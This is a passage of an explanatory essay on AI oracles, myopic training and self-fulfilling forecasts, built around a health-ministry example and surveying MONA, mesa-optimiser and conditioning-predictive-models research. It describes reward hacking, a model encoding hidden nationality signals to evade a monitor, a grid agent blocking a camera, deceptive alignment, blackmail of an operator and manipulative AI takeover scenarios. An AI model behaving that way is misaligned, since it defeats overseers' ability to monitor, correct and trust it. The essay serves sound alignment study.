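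The list of actions can also be too coarse. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, which leaves the forecaster free to influence what he orders. Similarly, if the ministry lists only "vaccinate", the forecast can still affect how many doses it buys. The ministry can make the list finer and search it by splitting it in half, asking which half holds the better action, and repeating. Twenty comparisons are enough for about a million actions. Hudson shows that the forecaster still has an incentive to be honest in this search.

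If all of this holds, the oracles have no reason to steer the ministry towards sealing off the province. The ministry may still seal it off if the province is on the list and the oracles honestly forecast that doing so would save the most lives.

### Reporting a range that leaves nothing to choose

Heitzig accepts that a forecast will influence people, since that is why they ask for one. He considers it dangerous to let the oracle choose among several forecasts that would each come true if reported. His oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and a rule written in advance determines the set.

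A rule that only requires the true probability to end up inside the announced set still leaves the oracle to choose between outcomes. In Heitzig's example, a start-up will probably fail if the oracle says 10% and probably succeed if it says 90%, so announcing either number alone would satisfy the rule. The range from 0% to 100% always satisfies it too.

Heitzig asks for more. Somebody who hears a range may settle on any part of it and act on that. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event when people act on the set $C$, and let $f(\emptyset)$ be the probability when the oracle gives no answer. Then define an operator that collects the results of every possible reading:

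$$F(C)=\{f(C') : C'\subseteq C\}.$$

The oracle's answer $C$ must satisfy $F(C)=C$, which means that every way of reading $C$ leads to a probability in $C$, and every probability in $C$ results from some reading. The oracle reports the smallest such $C$. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one exists, because adding probabilities to $C$ never removes any from $F(C)$.

The smallest set can be full of gaps, so Heitzig also gives a version that reports an interval. Suppose the ministry asks how likely a medicine is to run short this winter. Without a forecast the probability is 30%. Pharmacies stockpile when they expect a shortage, so announcing a single probability $p$ makes the true probability

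$$g(p)=0.2+0.6p,$$

and pharmacies that hear a range act on its midpoint. The answer must contain 30%, the result of saying nothing. Somebody might act on 30%, which would make the probability 38%, so the answer must contain that too. Acting on 38% leads to 42.8%, then to 45.7%, and the sequence climbs towards 50%, the only honest single forecast. The interval from 30% to 50% needs no further additions, because no way of acting on it leads outside it. So the oracle reports "30% to 50%".

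Heitzig proves that the answer always runs from the no-forecast baseline to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. The theorem requires that $g$ is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that announcing a range never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the single values in it.

The method rules out strange self-fulfilling forecasts, provided that the baseline doesn't lead to them. It also removes any reward for a predictable outcome, because no score is used to choose the set. Heitzig offers it to the Scientist AI programme, whose designers want written criteria for choosing between fixed points.

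Reporting an interval sacrifices precision, most of all on the questions a health ministry asks most. Suppose the toll has an 80% chance of exceeding 40,000 if there is no forecast, and the ministry buys more vaccine the higher the forecast, so a forecast of $p$ changes the probability to $g(p)=0.8-0.6p$. The only single forecast that would still be accurate after the ministry acted on it is 50%, and stable training would find it. But a ministry that acted on 80% would cut the probability to 32%, so the interval has to stretch from 32% to 80%. Heitzig's baseline-to-equilibrium theorem doesn't cover a falling response like this one, although a smallest interval still exists.

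A wide interval leaves the decision to its readers. Heitzig suggests that a safety check on an AI system could compare the top of the range with its limit for acceptable harm, so that uncertainty leads the check to block the action. In a ministry, uncertainty may instead lead to an intervention. If officials had resolved to seal off the worst-hit province whenever the risk might exceed 75%, they would do so after an answer of "32% to 80%" but not after an answer of "50%".

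In the bank-run case, the interval depends heavily on the baseline. If a run has a 59% chance without any forecast, the oracle reports 10% to 59%, but if that chance is 61%, it reports 61% to 90%. Heitzig's more even-handed variant includes every self-fulfilling forecast, whichever side of the tipping point the baseline is on. For the start-up, the interval is then 10% to 90%. In his example, a founder who hears this has about a 41% chance of success, compared with 40% without a forecast.

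The rule leaves the oracle no choice only if the numbers fed into the rule are right. A person, or more likely a trained network, has to estimate what would happen after each answer the oracle might give, and after no answer. We can observe the outcome only for the answer the oracle actually gives, and Heitzig lists how to estimate the others as an open question. A network that had learned a preference of its own could move its estimate of the baseline from 59% to 61%, and no later record would show the error.

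## Myopia: what limiting a system to the present answer does and does not prevent

Myopic designs keep the ordinary scoring rule and try to remove the later questions that make manipulation worthwhile, which means setting $n$ to zero in the inequality $pgn>c$.

In reinforcement learning, engineers do this through the discounted return. If $r_t$ is the reward for the present step and $r_{t+1}$ the reward for the next one, training favours choices that raise

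$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. At 0, only $r_t$ remains.

Suppose the health ministry's oracle could raise a false alarm about the hospitals' record-keeping. The lie costs it half a point now, but persuades the ministry to let it correct the records itself, which is worth 0.1 points on every later question. Its return changes by

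$$-0.5+0.1(\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)=-0.5+\frac{0.1\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the oracle gains 0.4 points by lying, but with 0.8 it loses 0.1 points. With a discount factor of zero, it loses half a point by lying, however large the later gain.

Now suppose the ministry asks how many deaths the hospitals will record tomorrow, and an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.6 points. The oracle could instead forecast zero and word its answer to alarm a clerk into shutting down the registry for the day. If this works four times in five, scoring one point when it works and nothing otherwise, the expected score is 0.8. The discount factor doesn't affect this comparison, because the shutdown and its reward belong to the same question. The same is true of a one-shot self-fulfilling forecast.

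The discount factor also applies per reward, regardless of how much time passes between rewards. If the ministry asks about the toll in 2036 and waits until then to score the answer, the oracle's next reward is ten years away. Even with a discount factor of zero, it can still gain from anything that happens in between.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted reasoning

Both calculations assume that the oracle maximises the return its engineers specified. But engineers control its training directly and its reasoning only indirectly. Training is myopic if the reward for an answer includes nothing after the current step or episode, and reasoning is myopic if the trained system gives no weight to what happens after that point.

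A model trained with a discount factor of zero might still have an aim that extends years ahead, and answer accurately for now because accuracy serves that aim. It would get the same reward as a model with no such aim, so training would not favour either. How a model could acquire such an aim is a question about inner optimisers. But training with a discount factor of zero can also reward investment in the future in ways that don't require the model to have any aims.

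### Learners that invested in the future anyway

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change their own future inputs. It presents two tests simple enough that a learner able to benefit from such changes would almost certainly discover how.

In one test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

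| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting now earns half a point more than cooperating but lowers the next round's payoff by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Cooperating is better if the discount factor is above 0.5, but the discount factor in the experiment was zero, so a properly myopic learner should always defect.

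The other test is closer to forecasting. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes fully predictable at the next step. That false prediction increases the expected squared error at the current step by about 0.25 but reduces later error.

Under ordinary training methods, the learners almost never made these investments. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes settings such as the learning rate. It runs many learners at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Each learner still updated only on its present reward. But a learner that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher at the next comparison, so its copies spread, and large populations often ended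 up cooperating. Larger populations and shorter intervals between comparisons both made this more common.

One explanation is that the comparison rewards results over more than one step, but the effect also appeared when the comparison came after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspect that selection also favors cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit.

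A control experiment with no population supports them. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, went on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, again with a discount factor of zero. Most of the learner's cooperative moves followed another cooperative move, so its estimates credited cooperation with a reward that the previous move had earned. These learners consisted of only a number or two, so scheming can't explain their cooperation.

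The paper's remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so the benefit of a learner's investment goes to whichever learner arrives next. In both tests this reduced the behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with a comparison after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not help, however, in a simulated news service, where a small network learned to predict which articles users would click and each recommendation altered the users' interests and their loyalty to the service. With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Once accuracy passed 60%, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The experimenters built the simulated users to drift under any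 recommender, so the result concerns only how much selection speeds up the drift.

Even if the ministry sets the discount factor to zero in every oracle it trains, it can still select for influence by renewing the contracts of the most accurate ones. It could try context swapping, moving each oracle to a different province every year. If an oracle had made one province's death toll easier to predict, its successor there would get the advantage. The news experiment is a reason not to rely on context swapping.

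### A room that opens after the scoring

Boxed Myopic AI deals with the shut-down registry by fixing every reward before the system can affect the outside world. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) put the computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to leave, the program completes the episode with a reward of zero for each remaining step before the door opens. A time limit ends the episode even if the operator never presses the button.

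The system counts only the current episode's rewards, and it can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, when it can no longer earn reward from that episode. The low-bandwidth oracle also counted only its next reward, but a hostile AI outside could still reward it before the episode ended, which the sealed room prevents.

The ambiguity of the box and the camera also arises here, because the computer stores the rewards in its memory. If the system takes its reward to be the number in a certain memory cell rather than the number the operator typed, it has a reason to trick him so that, once he is outside, he starts a process that later rewrites the cell.

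Cohen and colleagues therefore make the system favour world models that need little memory to compute what happens during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the episode's rewards needs more memory than one in which everything beyond the door stays frozen until the door opens, because it must include those events in its computation while the episode runs. If a model needs $\ell$ memory cells, its starting weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At $\beta=0.5$, ten extra cells reduce the weight about a thousandfold.

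They call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events caused by the episode's actions. They prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the system eventually plans only with benign models approaches one. The proof assumes that the true world is among the models considered, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

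The memory assumption is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The paper reports that the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks used more memory in larger environments.

The theorem also gives no date by which the system becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the system will learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside to plan anything there. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over in some episodes while it is learning. Nobody can run the algorithm as written, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

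The operator of an oracle in such a room cannot know next year's death toll, so he can reward only what he can judge before he leaves, such as an argument or a research plan. The system is therefore rewarded for being convincing, and for being correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a fault that people can safely correct by trial and error. In the next episode, for example, a better-informed team could ask for the strongest argument against the previous answer.

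They take blackmail more seriously. The system could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it the highest score, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call the damage off. They reply that the system can cause damage only through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

That works for a threat, which the operator recognises as one, but not for a mistaken vaccine design that persuades him, which he will carry out of the room in good faith. The theorem shows only that the system didn't choose the design for its effect outside the room, not what that effect will be.

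### Approval in place of later rewards

A sealed room suits work that is finished before anyone acts on it, but many tasks take several steps, and the world responds after each one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a form of myopic training for such tasks, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Filan (2025), introducing a podcast interview with co-author David Lindner, describes it as optimising actions according to a human's sense of whether they are generally good.

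Suppose the ministry lets its oracle define which deaths count towards the toll, and then asks it to forecast the toll. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the reward for an accurate forecast back to the earlier step, so it favours definitions that make the toll easy to predict. Under MONA, the reward for each step is

$$r^I+r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A statistician would mark the definition on its merits, without seeing the forecast or its score. The oracle can still learn to take steps that are useful later, but only steps whose usefulness the statistician can see in advance.

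Farquhar and colleagues call a strategy a multi-step reward hack if it earns a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want and needs at least two steps that would each fail alone. They prove that a MONA system has an incentive to control the reward and approval for its present step, but none to control later states or rewards. It therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

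The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback in each. Two of the environments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The programming test resembles the ministry's problem. The model wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned points for test cases that were valid and correct, but not for covering the task properly. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial test cases that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned lower measured rewards, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both results come from ten training runs per method.

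In the loan test, the model rewrote an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinarily trained model encoded nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it wrote of a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with identical finances, it wrote that the tiny margin needed careful consideration. The monitor did not detect this. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, this model's performance collapsed, while the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

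The third environment was a small grid in which a program pushes blocks into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, so the intended solution earns one point. A program that first obstructs the camera's view can push in two. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so the second block raises the total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The fully myopic program pushed in one block, whereas programs that counted rewards further ahead learned to obstruct the camera. Adding random errors to the approval made the myopic program less reliable at the task. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without leading the program to obstruct the camera.

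These results support the theorem in cases where the hack is obvious. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, because both language-model tests had only two steps, so MONA had only one link between steps to cut.

MONA reduces performance somewhat by design, because the overseer can't approve a brilliant step whose purpose she doesn't understand. An example is the 37th move in the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at the time. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

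Myopia also does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming test, the model could have written code that looked up the expected answer to each test case. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough that an overseer can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable harm. An oracle's whole answer is often a single step, which may be long.

### Where the foresight goes

Richard Ngo argued that this kind of design moves foresight from the trained system to the overseer without making that foresight safer. If the system doesn't work out which actions lead to good results, the overseer must, and the system will then learn to do whatever she expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge Ngo's 2020 objections to myopic training.

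Part of his case is mathematical. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. Define an ordinary reward

$$r(s,a)=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

A far-sighted system that maximises its discounted total of $r$ will choose the same actions as a myopic system that maximises $M$. Suppose the approval $M$ for an action is 10, the best approval available afterwards is 8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The reward $r$ is then $10 - 0.9 \times 8 = 2.8$. The far-sighted system adds the discounted value of what comes next, which is 7.2, for a total of 10. So far-sighted training can reward any behaviour that myopic training can.

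The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of feedback are equally safe. Defenders of myopic training reply that people make mistakes in giving both, but the consequences differ. A program rewarded for each berry it collects has a reason to seize all the land where berries grow. An overseer who rates its actions one at a time would disapprove on seeing it start to seize land.

Ngo answers that an overseer who notices the land-grab could penalise it just as well with an ordinary reward. The overseer is also under pressure to approve of it. If she wants a system that competes with far-sighted ones, she has to favour steps that gain useful resources, since those are the steps she predicts will lead to good outcomes.

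The overseer of a myopic system will also be tempted to wait for the results of an action before judging it. Often she can't tell whether sending an email was wise until the reply arrives. Ordinary training can give no reward for the email and reward the reply instead, but a myopic overseer has to judge the email at once. If she waits until the task is finished, and the steps together deceive her about the result, she will approve every one of them.

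A further experiment in *MONA* supports Ngo on this point. In the loan test, the experimenters replaced the overseer's judgement with an outcome. A frozen copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the result was used as the approval. Although the model being trained was still fully myopic, it soon learned again to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, because the frozen copy responded to that signal.

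Delegation can have the same effect even when nobody waits for the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who sets up a prediction market to estimate how useful each step will be. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, predict a high reward, and raise the approval without explaining why. A ministry that used one oracle's forecasts to approve another oracle's steps would run the same risk.

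Ngo also doubts that systems tamper with their rewards by accident. He thinks catastrophic tampering is too difficult to happen unless a system intends it, so developers should concentrate on preventing the intention, and myopic training does little to help with that. The loan test gives some reason to disagree. Under ordinary training, the system first learned a way of using nationality that needed little coordination between the two steps, and only later learned a better way that required coordination. Rewards can evidently produce a fairly elaborate deception in stages, at least on a small scale.

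The remaining dispute is mostly about how capable the overseer is. If she understands more than the system she is training, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, she can approve good steps without relying on outcomes. If the system understands much more than she does, she must either forgo its best ideas or approve steps she can't evaluate.

Far-sighted approval may also affect the kind of system that training produces. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop aims that extend beyond the episode. He includes training that uses short episodes to produce long-term optimisation. MONA seems to fit that description because it teaches the system to make plans that extend well past the present step, although it removes the reward for acting on aims beyond the episode.

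### Myopic systems that act as if they cared

Even a system whose reasoning is myopic might give up reward now to gain more later. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 post by Xu and Hubinger, explores this with a button that gives the system one point in the present episode and takes away ten in the next. A myopic system should press the button. Refusing to press it is a simple model of deception, which involves the same trade-off.

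Yet a system might not press because the system in the previous episode was a near-copy. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it ends up with $1-10=-9$. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it ends up with zero. Its objective covers only its own episode, but it treats its choice as evidence about a choice already made. A system that considered only the effects of its choice would press, because it can't change the previous episode.

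Uncertainty about which episode it is in can have a similar effect on a system. Suppose that pressing the button takes ten points from every system after the thousandth episode. A system that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being in one of those later episodes will refrain, even if it cares only about its own points. Similarly, an oracle that couldn't tell whether it was in training or in use might behave deceptively in training because it might be the one to benefit.

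In one of the post's cases, a system can press one button to stop the environment and earn a point, or another to lose a point and give its predecessor ten. It might press the second button if it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist.

All these cases require a system that reasons about copies of itself in rather unusual ways. Xu and Hubinger suggest training systems that don't reason this way, so that they always defect against their copies and never doubt which episode they are in. Causal decision theory, under which a system considers only what its choice will cause, meets several of these requirements. But a system that followed it might rewrite itself to follow another theory that performed better.

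Ordinary training may help prevent collusion. A commenter on the post expects policy-gradient training to teach systems to defect in such dilemmas, provided the training includes similar ones, but expects some collusion if developers select between whole systems, as in population-based training. Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) offers a decision theory called LCDT as proof that a system could optimise and still only imitate. LCDT requires designers to specify what counts as an agent. Hubinger considers this unnatural enough that he doesn't expect the eventual solution to look much like LCDT.

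Myopia also doesn't restrict which goal the system pursues within the episode. Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions, including "do not press the button", is consistent with some myopic goal. For example, suppose the ministry trains its oracle to write what an ambitious former minister would have written, and scores each memo only on how closely it matches his. The oracle gains nothing from later memos. But if the minister spent ten years manoeuvring to take over the treasury, a good imitation will contain the same manoeuvres in the same order, and they will work just as well.

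Myopia still helps, because a myopic imitator has no reason to copy the minister badly today so that he will be easier to copy tomorrow. If it copies a harmless person accurately, its answers should be about as harmless as hers. But an inaccurate imitator could be dangerous. The post describes one that sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that people like to acquire them, and tries to turn the universe into paperclips.

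### Which interventions lose their reward

For the ministry's oracle, the effect of a myopic objective depends on how the intervention would pay:

| What the oracle might do | Does a discount factor of zero remove the reward? | What else the ministry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lie today to gain control of the records for later questions | Yes | No selection between oracles on results they can influence |
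| Get a clerk to shut the registry before tomorrow's count | No | A score that is final before anyone acts on the answer |
| Forecast 11,300 deaths, so that officials seal off a province to match | No | Scoring on unread answers, or a rule that fixes which forecast to report |
| Recommend sealing off the province because the overseer will approve | No | An overseer who can recognise a bad plan |
| Reproduce the long-term plan of the person it imitates | No | A harmless person to imitate |

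The single "yes" covers a large class of dangers, including most reasons an oracle might have to resist being switched off or to acquire computers for future questions. But it describes only what training rewards, so an oracle that had come to value later influence for its own sake could still tell the lie about the records, even though it would lose half a point.

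## How training can put goals inside a predictor

An oracle could come to value influence for its own sake even if its training never rewarded influence, because training scores a model's answers, not the procedure that produces them. Two procedures that give the same forecasts for thirty years of hospital records get the same score, but they may give different answers once the health ministry starts acting on live forecasts.

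### Oracles that old records cannot tell apart

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes several ways in which oracles with identical training scores could differ. For example, one might forecast the real world, while another forecasts the world as it would be without its answer. Suppose 60,000 people will die if the ministry hears no forecast, but a forecast of 45,000 would come true because the ministry would buy some vaccine in response. The first oracle reports 45,000 and the second reports 60,000.

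Oracles might also differ in whether they consider an answer's effects when choosing it. The post calls an oracle consequence-blind if it never does. Forecasting an imaginary world doesn't guarantee that an oracle is consequence-blind. Someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman knows that the fight is fictional, but may still pick the answer that will impress his friends. Similarly, an oracle could forecast what would happen without its answer, and still adjust the number to influence the real ministry. Engineers could try to keep the oracle from knowing that it exists, but it might infer its existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

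Oracles whose goals include later questions can also have opposite incentives. Maximising total accuracy favours a large number of easy questions, while minimising total error favours no questions at all. A commenter objected that oracles would obviously be myopic by default. The reply was that myopia is more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes towards it and nobody can guarantee it or test for it.

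A subtler difference is whether the oracle's goal is to give the best estimate now or to have its forecast turn out right. Suppose that in January it forecasts 40,000 deaths, and in June the ministry asks whether a second round of vaccination is worthwhile. If the toll is heading for 40,000 without the second round, an oracle whose goal is to make its January forecast come true will advise against vaccinating again. Finally, an oracle that treats its choice as evidence about what its copies choose could cooperate with them across questions, which would undo much of the benefit of myopia.

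The post gives one good reason for optimism. Working out which report would score best takes a calculation that honest reporting doesn't need, and doing it doesn't improve the score on old records. If training favours simple procedures, it should favour honest reporting. Even so, the post describes an oracle that is blind to all its effects as unlikely to arise by default, and identifies no training method that would make it likely.

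### A search inside the model

Some of the procedures that fit the records might contain a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was one. An inner optimiser (the paper's term is "mesa-optimiser") is a trained model that runs such a search though nobody designed it to.

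Their toy model explains why training might produce one. Let $P$ be the total effort that training can spend, $N$ the number of distinct situations the model has to handle, and $f(x)$ the cost of building in a search that contributes $x$ to each situation. The effort that benefits each situation is

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose training has 1,000 units of tuning to distribute, and building a search uses 600 of them but adds the equivalent of 20 units in every situation. With 10 situations, tuning the model separately for each gives 100 units per situation. Building the search gives only 60, with 40 from dividing up the remaining 400 units and 20 from the search. With 100 situations, separate tuning gives 10 units per situation, while building the search gives 4 + 20 = 24. A calculator has no use for a search, but a general oracle would benefit from one because it faces far more than 100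 kinds of question.

Learning to predict people also makes a model more likely to develop goals. People pursue goals, so a model that predicts them well probably has mechanisms for working out how to reach a goal, and training could reuse those mechanisms for the model's own search.

The search may have the wrong objective. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the agent meets a blue door. Similarly, the ministry's marks do not distinguish an objective based on actual deaths from one based on the registry's total.

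A capable inner optimiser might also hide its objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that goes through five episodes. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over all five. Training can change the robot only after the first two episodes. If the robot goes to B immediately, training replaces its objective and it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training leaves its objective unchanged and it reaches B in the other three.

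This strategy makes sense only if the robot's objective extends beyond the next training update, it knows which behavior training rewards, and it expects the threat of being changed to end. An oracle that met these conditions would forecast every old record accurately, so the ministry would see perfect marks, but it would begin to lie once in use.

In 2019, this argument had no examples to support it. The paper said that the systems of the time didn't produce dangerous inner optimisers, and that nobody could easily tell whether a given network was an optimiser.

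In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider prediction the easiest goal they know of to train into a model without making it deceptive. Deception is most likely to emerge when the intended goal is complicated, because a model that has some other goal and works out how to look obedient may then be simpler to produce. Satisfying human preferences is a complicated goal even for a system that understands the world well, while predicting the next word adds almost nothing to the understanding that a good predictor needs anyway. Training on text prediction also doesn't directly reward a model for caring about the future, and rewards it only slightly for understanding its own situation.

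A predictor must also represent how events turn into data, which makes the comparison less favourable than it first looks. For the ministry, this is the path from a death to a certificate to the registry. A model with the goal of gaining power would not need a fixed rule for unusual cases, since it could work out each time which answer best served that goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore recommends collecting data in the simplest possible way. If the argument is right, deceptive predictors are less likely than deceptive agents, but it rests on guesses about what is simple for a network to represent, which nobody has measured.

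### Imitating people who have aims

A model can also produce text that serves a goal the model doesn't have. If a finance official's memo argues for a bigger budget, a language model has to keep arguing for one to continue the memo accurately. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* argues that such models don't have preferences in the way agents do, only a prior, which is an estimate of how likely different worlds are. On this view, the goal belongs to the writer whose text the model is predicting.

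If that is right, prompting the model to imitate a different writer should remove the aim. The same model should argue for cuts when it continues an auditor's memo, whereas an inner optimiser whose goal was a larger budget would look for ways to promote it in the auditor's memo as well as the official's. But the ministry is no safer if it reads only the official's memos and follows their recommendations. It would still get the long-term plans of whoever the model imitates, as with the former minister who manoeuvred to take over the treasury.

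Simulated people can also behave unexpectedly because of how the model is used. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses running a company by having a model simulate an interview with Bill Gates. After enough suspiciously specific questions, the simulated Gates might conclude that he is in a simulation, and nobody knows what he would say then.

### When the likeliest author is a machine

The ministry could avoid the finance official by asking for text from someone harmless and brilliant. It might, for example, give the model a document headed "A complete cure for the disease", dated next year and endorsed by leading doctors, and ask it to write the rest. A model that predicts honestly has to estimate who would have written such a document.

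Sometimes the most likely source of the data a predictor sees is an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from two great human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that a version of GPT-3.5, after writing an article about the future of AI, attributed it to "an AI writer". When asked for the author at the start of the article, the model answered "Sophia". This is weak evidence that predictors infer AI authors, because developers had already tuned that model to act as an assistant.

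The predicted author might be a misaligned AI that wrote the document to manipulate its readers. Such an AI might expect people in other possible worlds to ask a predictor for a cure, and arrange its own world so that their predictor prints instructions for building a copy of the AI. The predictor only needs to guess well enough what the AI would write, and it can do that without being superintelligent or having goals.

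*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* works out the risk with Bayes' rule. Let $m$ be the model's probability that a manipulative AI already exists in the world it is predicting, and $x$ the probability that the document would appear if there were no such AI. If the AI would certainly produce the document, the probability that it is the author is

$$\frac{m}{m+(1-m)x}.$$

Suppose $m$ is one in 1,000:

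| Chance of the document without a manipulative AI | Chance that a manipulative AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

The more impressive the document the ministry asks for, the less it should trust the result. The chance of a complete cure within a year might be 1 in 10,000.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a manipulative AI would certainly produce the document. To do that, the AI would have to guess what the ministry will ask for and consider the effort worthwhile. If only one in 100 such AIs would produce it, the 50% in the table falls to 1%, although a sufficiently improbable request would still cancel this reduction.

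*Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses several remedies. Engineers could lower $m$ by training only on text from before capable AI existed, but this would discard recent medical knowledge. They could instead remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict it. The model may not learn this if some AI-written text remains, and even perfect filtering doesn't stop a predicted AI from getting people to write what it wants.

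The ministry could also describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, for example by including news that a solar flare had destroyed the chip factories or that a nuclear war had left only a few research teams at work. This reduces the chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI during the predicted year, but it can't rule out that an AI already exists and faked the news. Such strange news also makes the whole scenario less probable. To describe a world whose AIs are well designed, the ministry would need to know what a good design is. Accepting only proofs that a computer can check would block most manipulation, but few questions about a disease can be answered with such proofs.

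Smaller requests are more promising. Ten separate questions, each with a natural probability of one in ten, carry a risk of about 1% each and at most 10% together. This works only if the ministry doesn't feed each answer into the next question, because a year's research that appears overnight is even harder to explain than research that takes a year. The last remedy is to ask for nothing better than people could plausibly produce. The ministry would not get the cure, but it could still get the report that its own epidemiologists would write in six months.

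These remedies can conflict with the ones for self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a prompt tells the model that the random draw has hidden its answer, which happens 1% of the time. If a manipulative AI could rig the draw, that condition raises the risk of one from 0.1% to 9%. A comment on *conditioning generative models with restrictions* describes the same difficulty. Stopping a model from simulating itself, to avoid dangerous fixed points, leaves fewer innocent explanations for how advanced research reached the present.

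### Whether careful marking is enough

Some people think engineers can prevent self-fulfilling forecasts through credit assignment, which means controlling what improves a model's score. If engineers train a model only on forecasts that nobody read before the outcome was known, the model never gets a better score because its forecast influenced events. This is the central idea of the counterfactual oracle, and ordinary training on old records also meets the condition.

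Their opponents reply that a superintelligent model could work out from first principles that some answers make themselves true, even if it had never seen an example. It surely could, but knowing how to steer the world doesn't make a model prefer to do so. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that old data gives a model no reason either to take its own influence into account or to ignore it. Careful marking removes the reward for steering but doesn't determine which procedure the model has learned, which is why Hudson counts unwanted generalisation from historical data as a separate pathway.

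In a stranger scenario from this dispute, an oracle that has to continue a piece of text considers the hypothesis that a hostile AI has taken over and filled the solar system with copies of one continuation. The AI chose that continuation because writing it would turn the oracle hostile. Since these copies vastly outnumber all other continuations, the oracle judges this one the most likely and prints it, which leads to the takeover.

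Defenders of careful marking call this far-fetched and would gladly accept it in place of the dangers of agents. The oracle in the story is also only predicting, as in the case of the cure, so this isn't really a failure of credit assignment. The story depends on what the oracle treats as the source of its text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* contrasts a predictor that assumes a fixed source, such as certain websites between 2015 and 2022, with one that considers every process that could have generated its data, including simulations run by a future AI. The copies in the solar system would affect only the second kind of predictor, which unfortunately may be simpler to learn.

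### Honest forecasts and welcome ones

Developers rarely release a pure predictor. After pretraining a model to predict text, they usually train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the model more likely to give answers that raters prefer. A rater may prefer a forecast because it is accurate, or because it is stated confidently and matches her own view.

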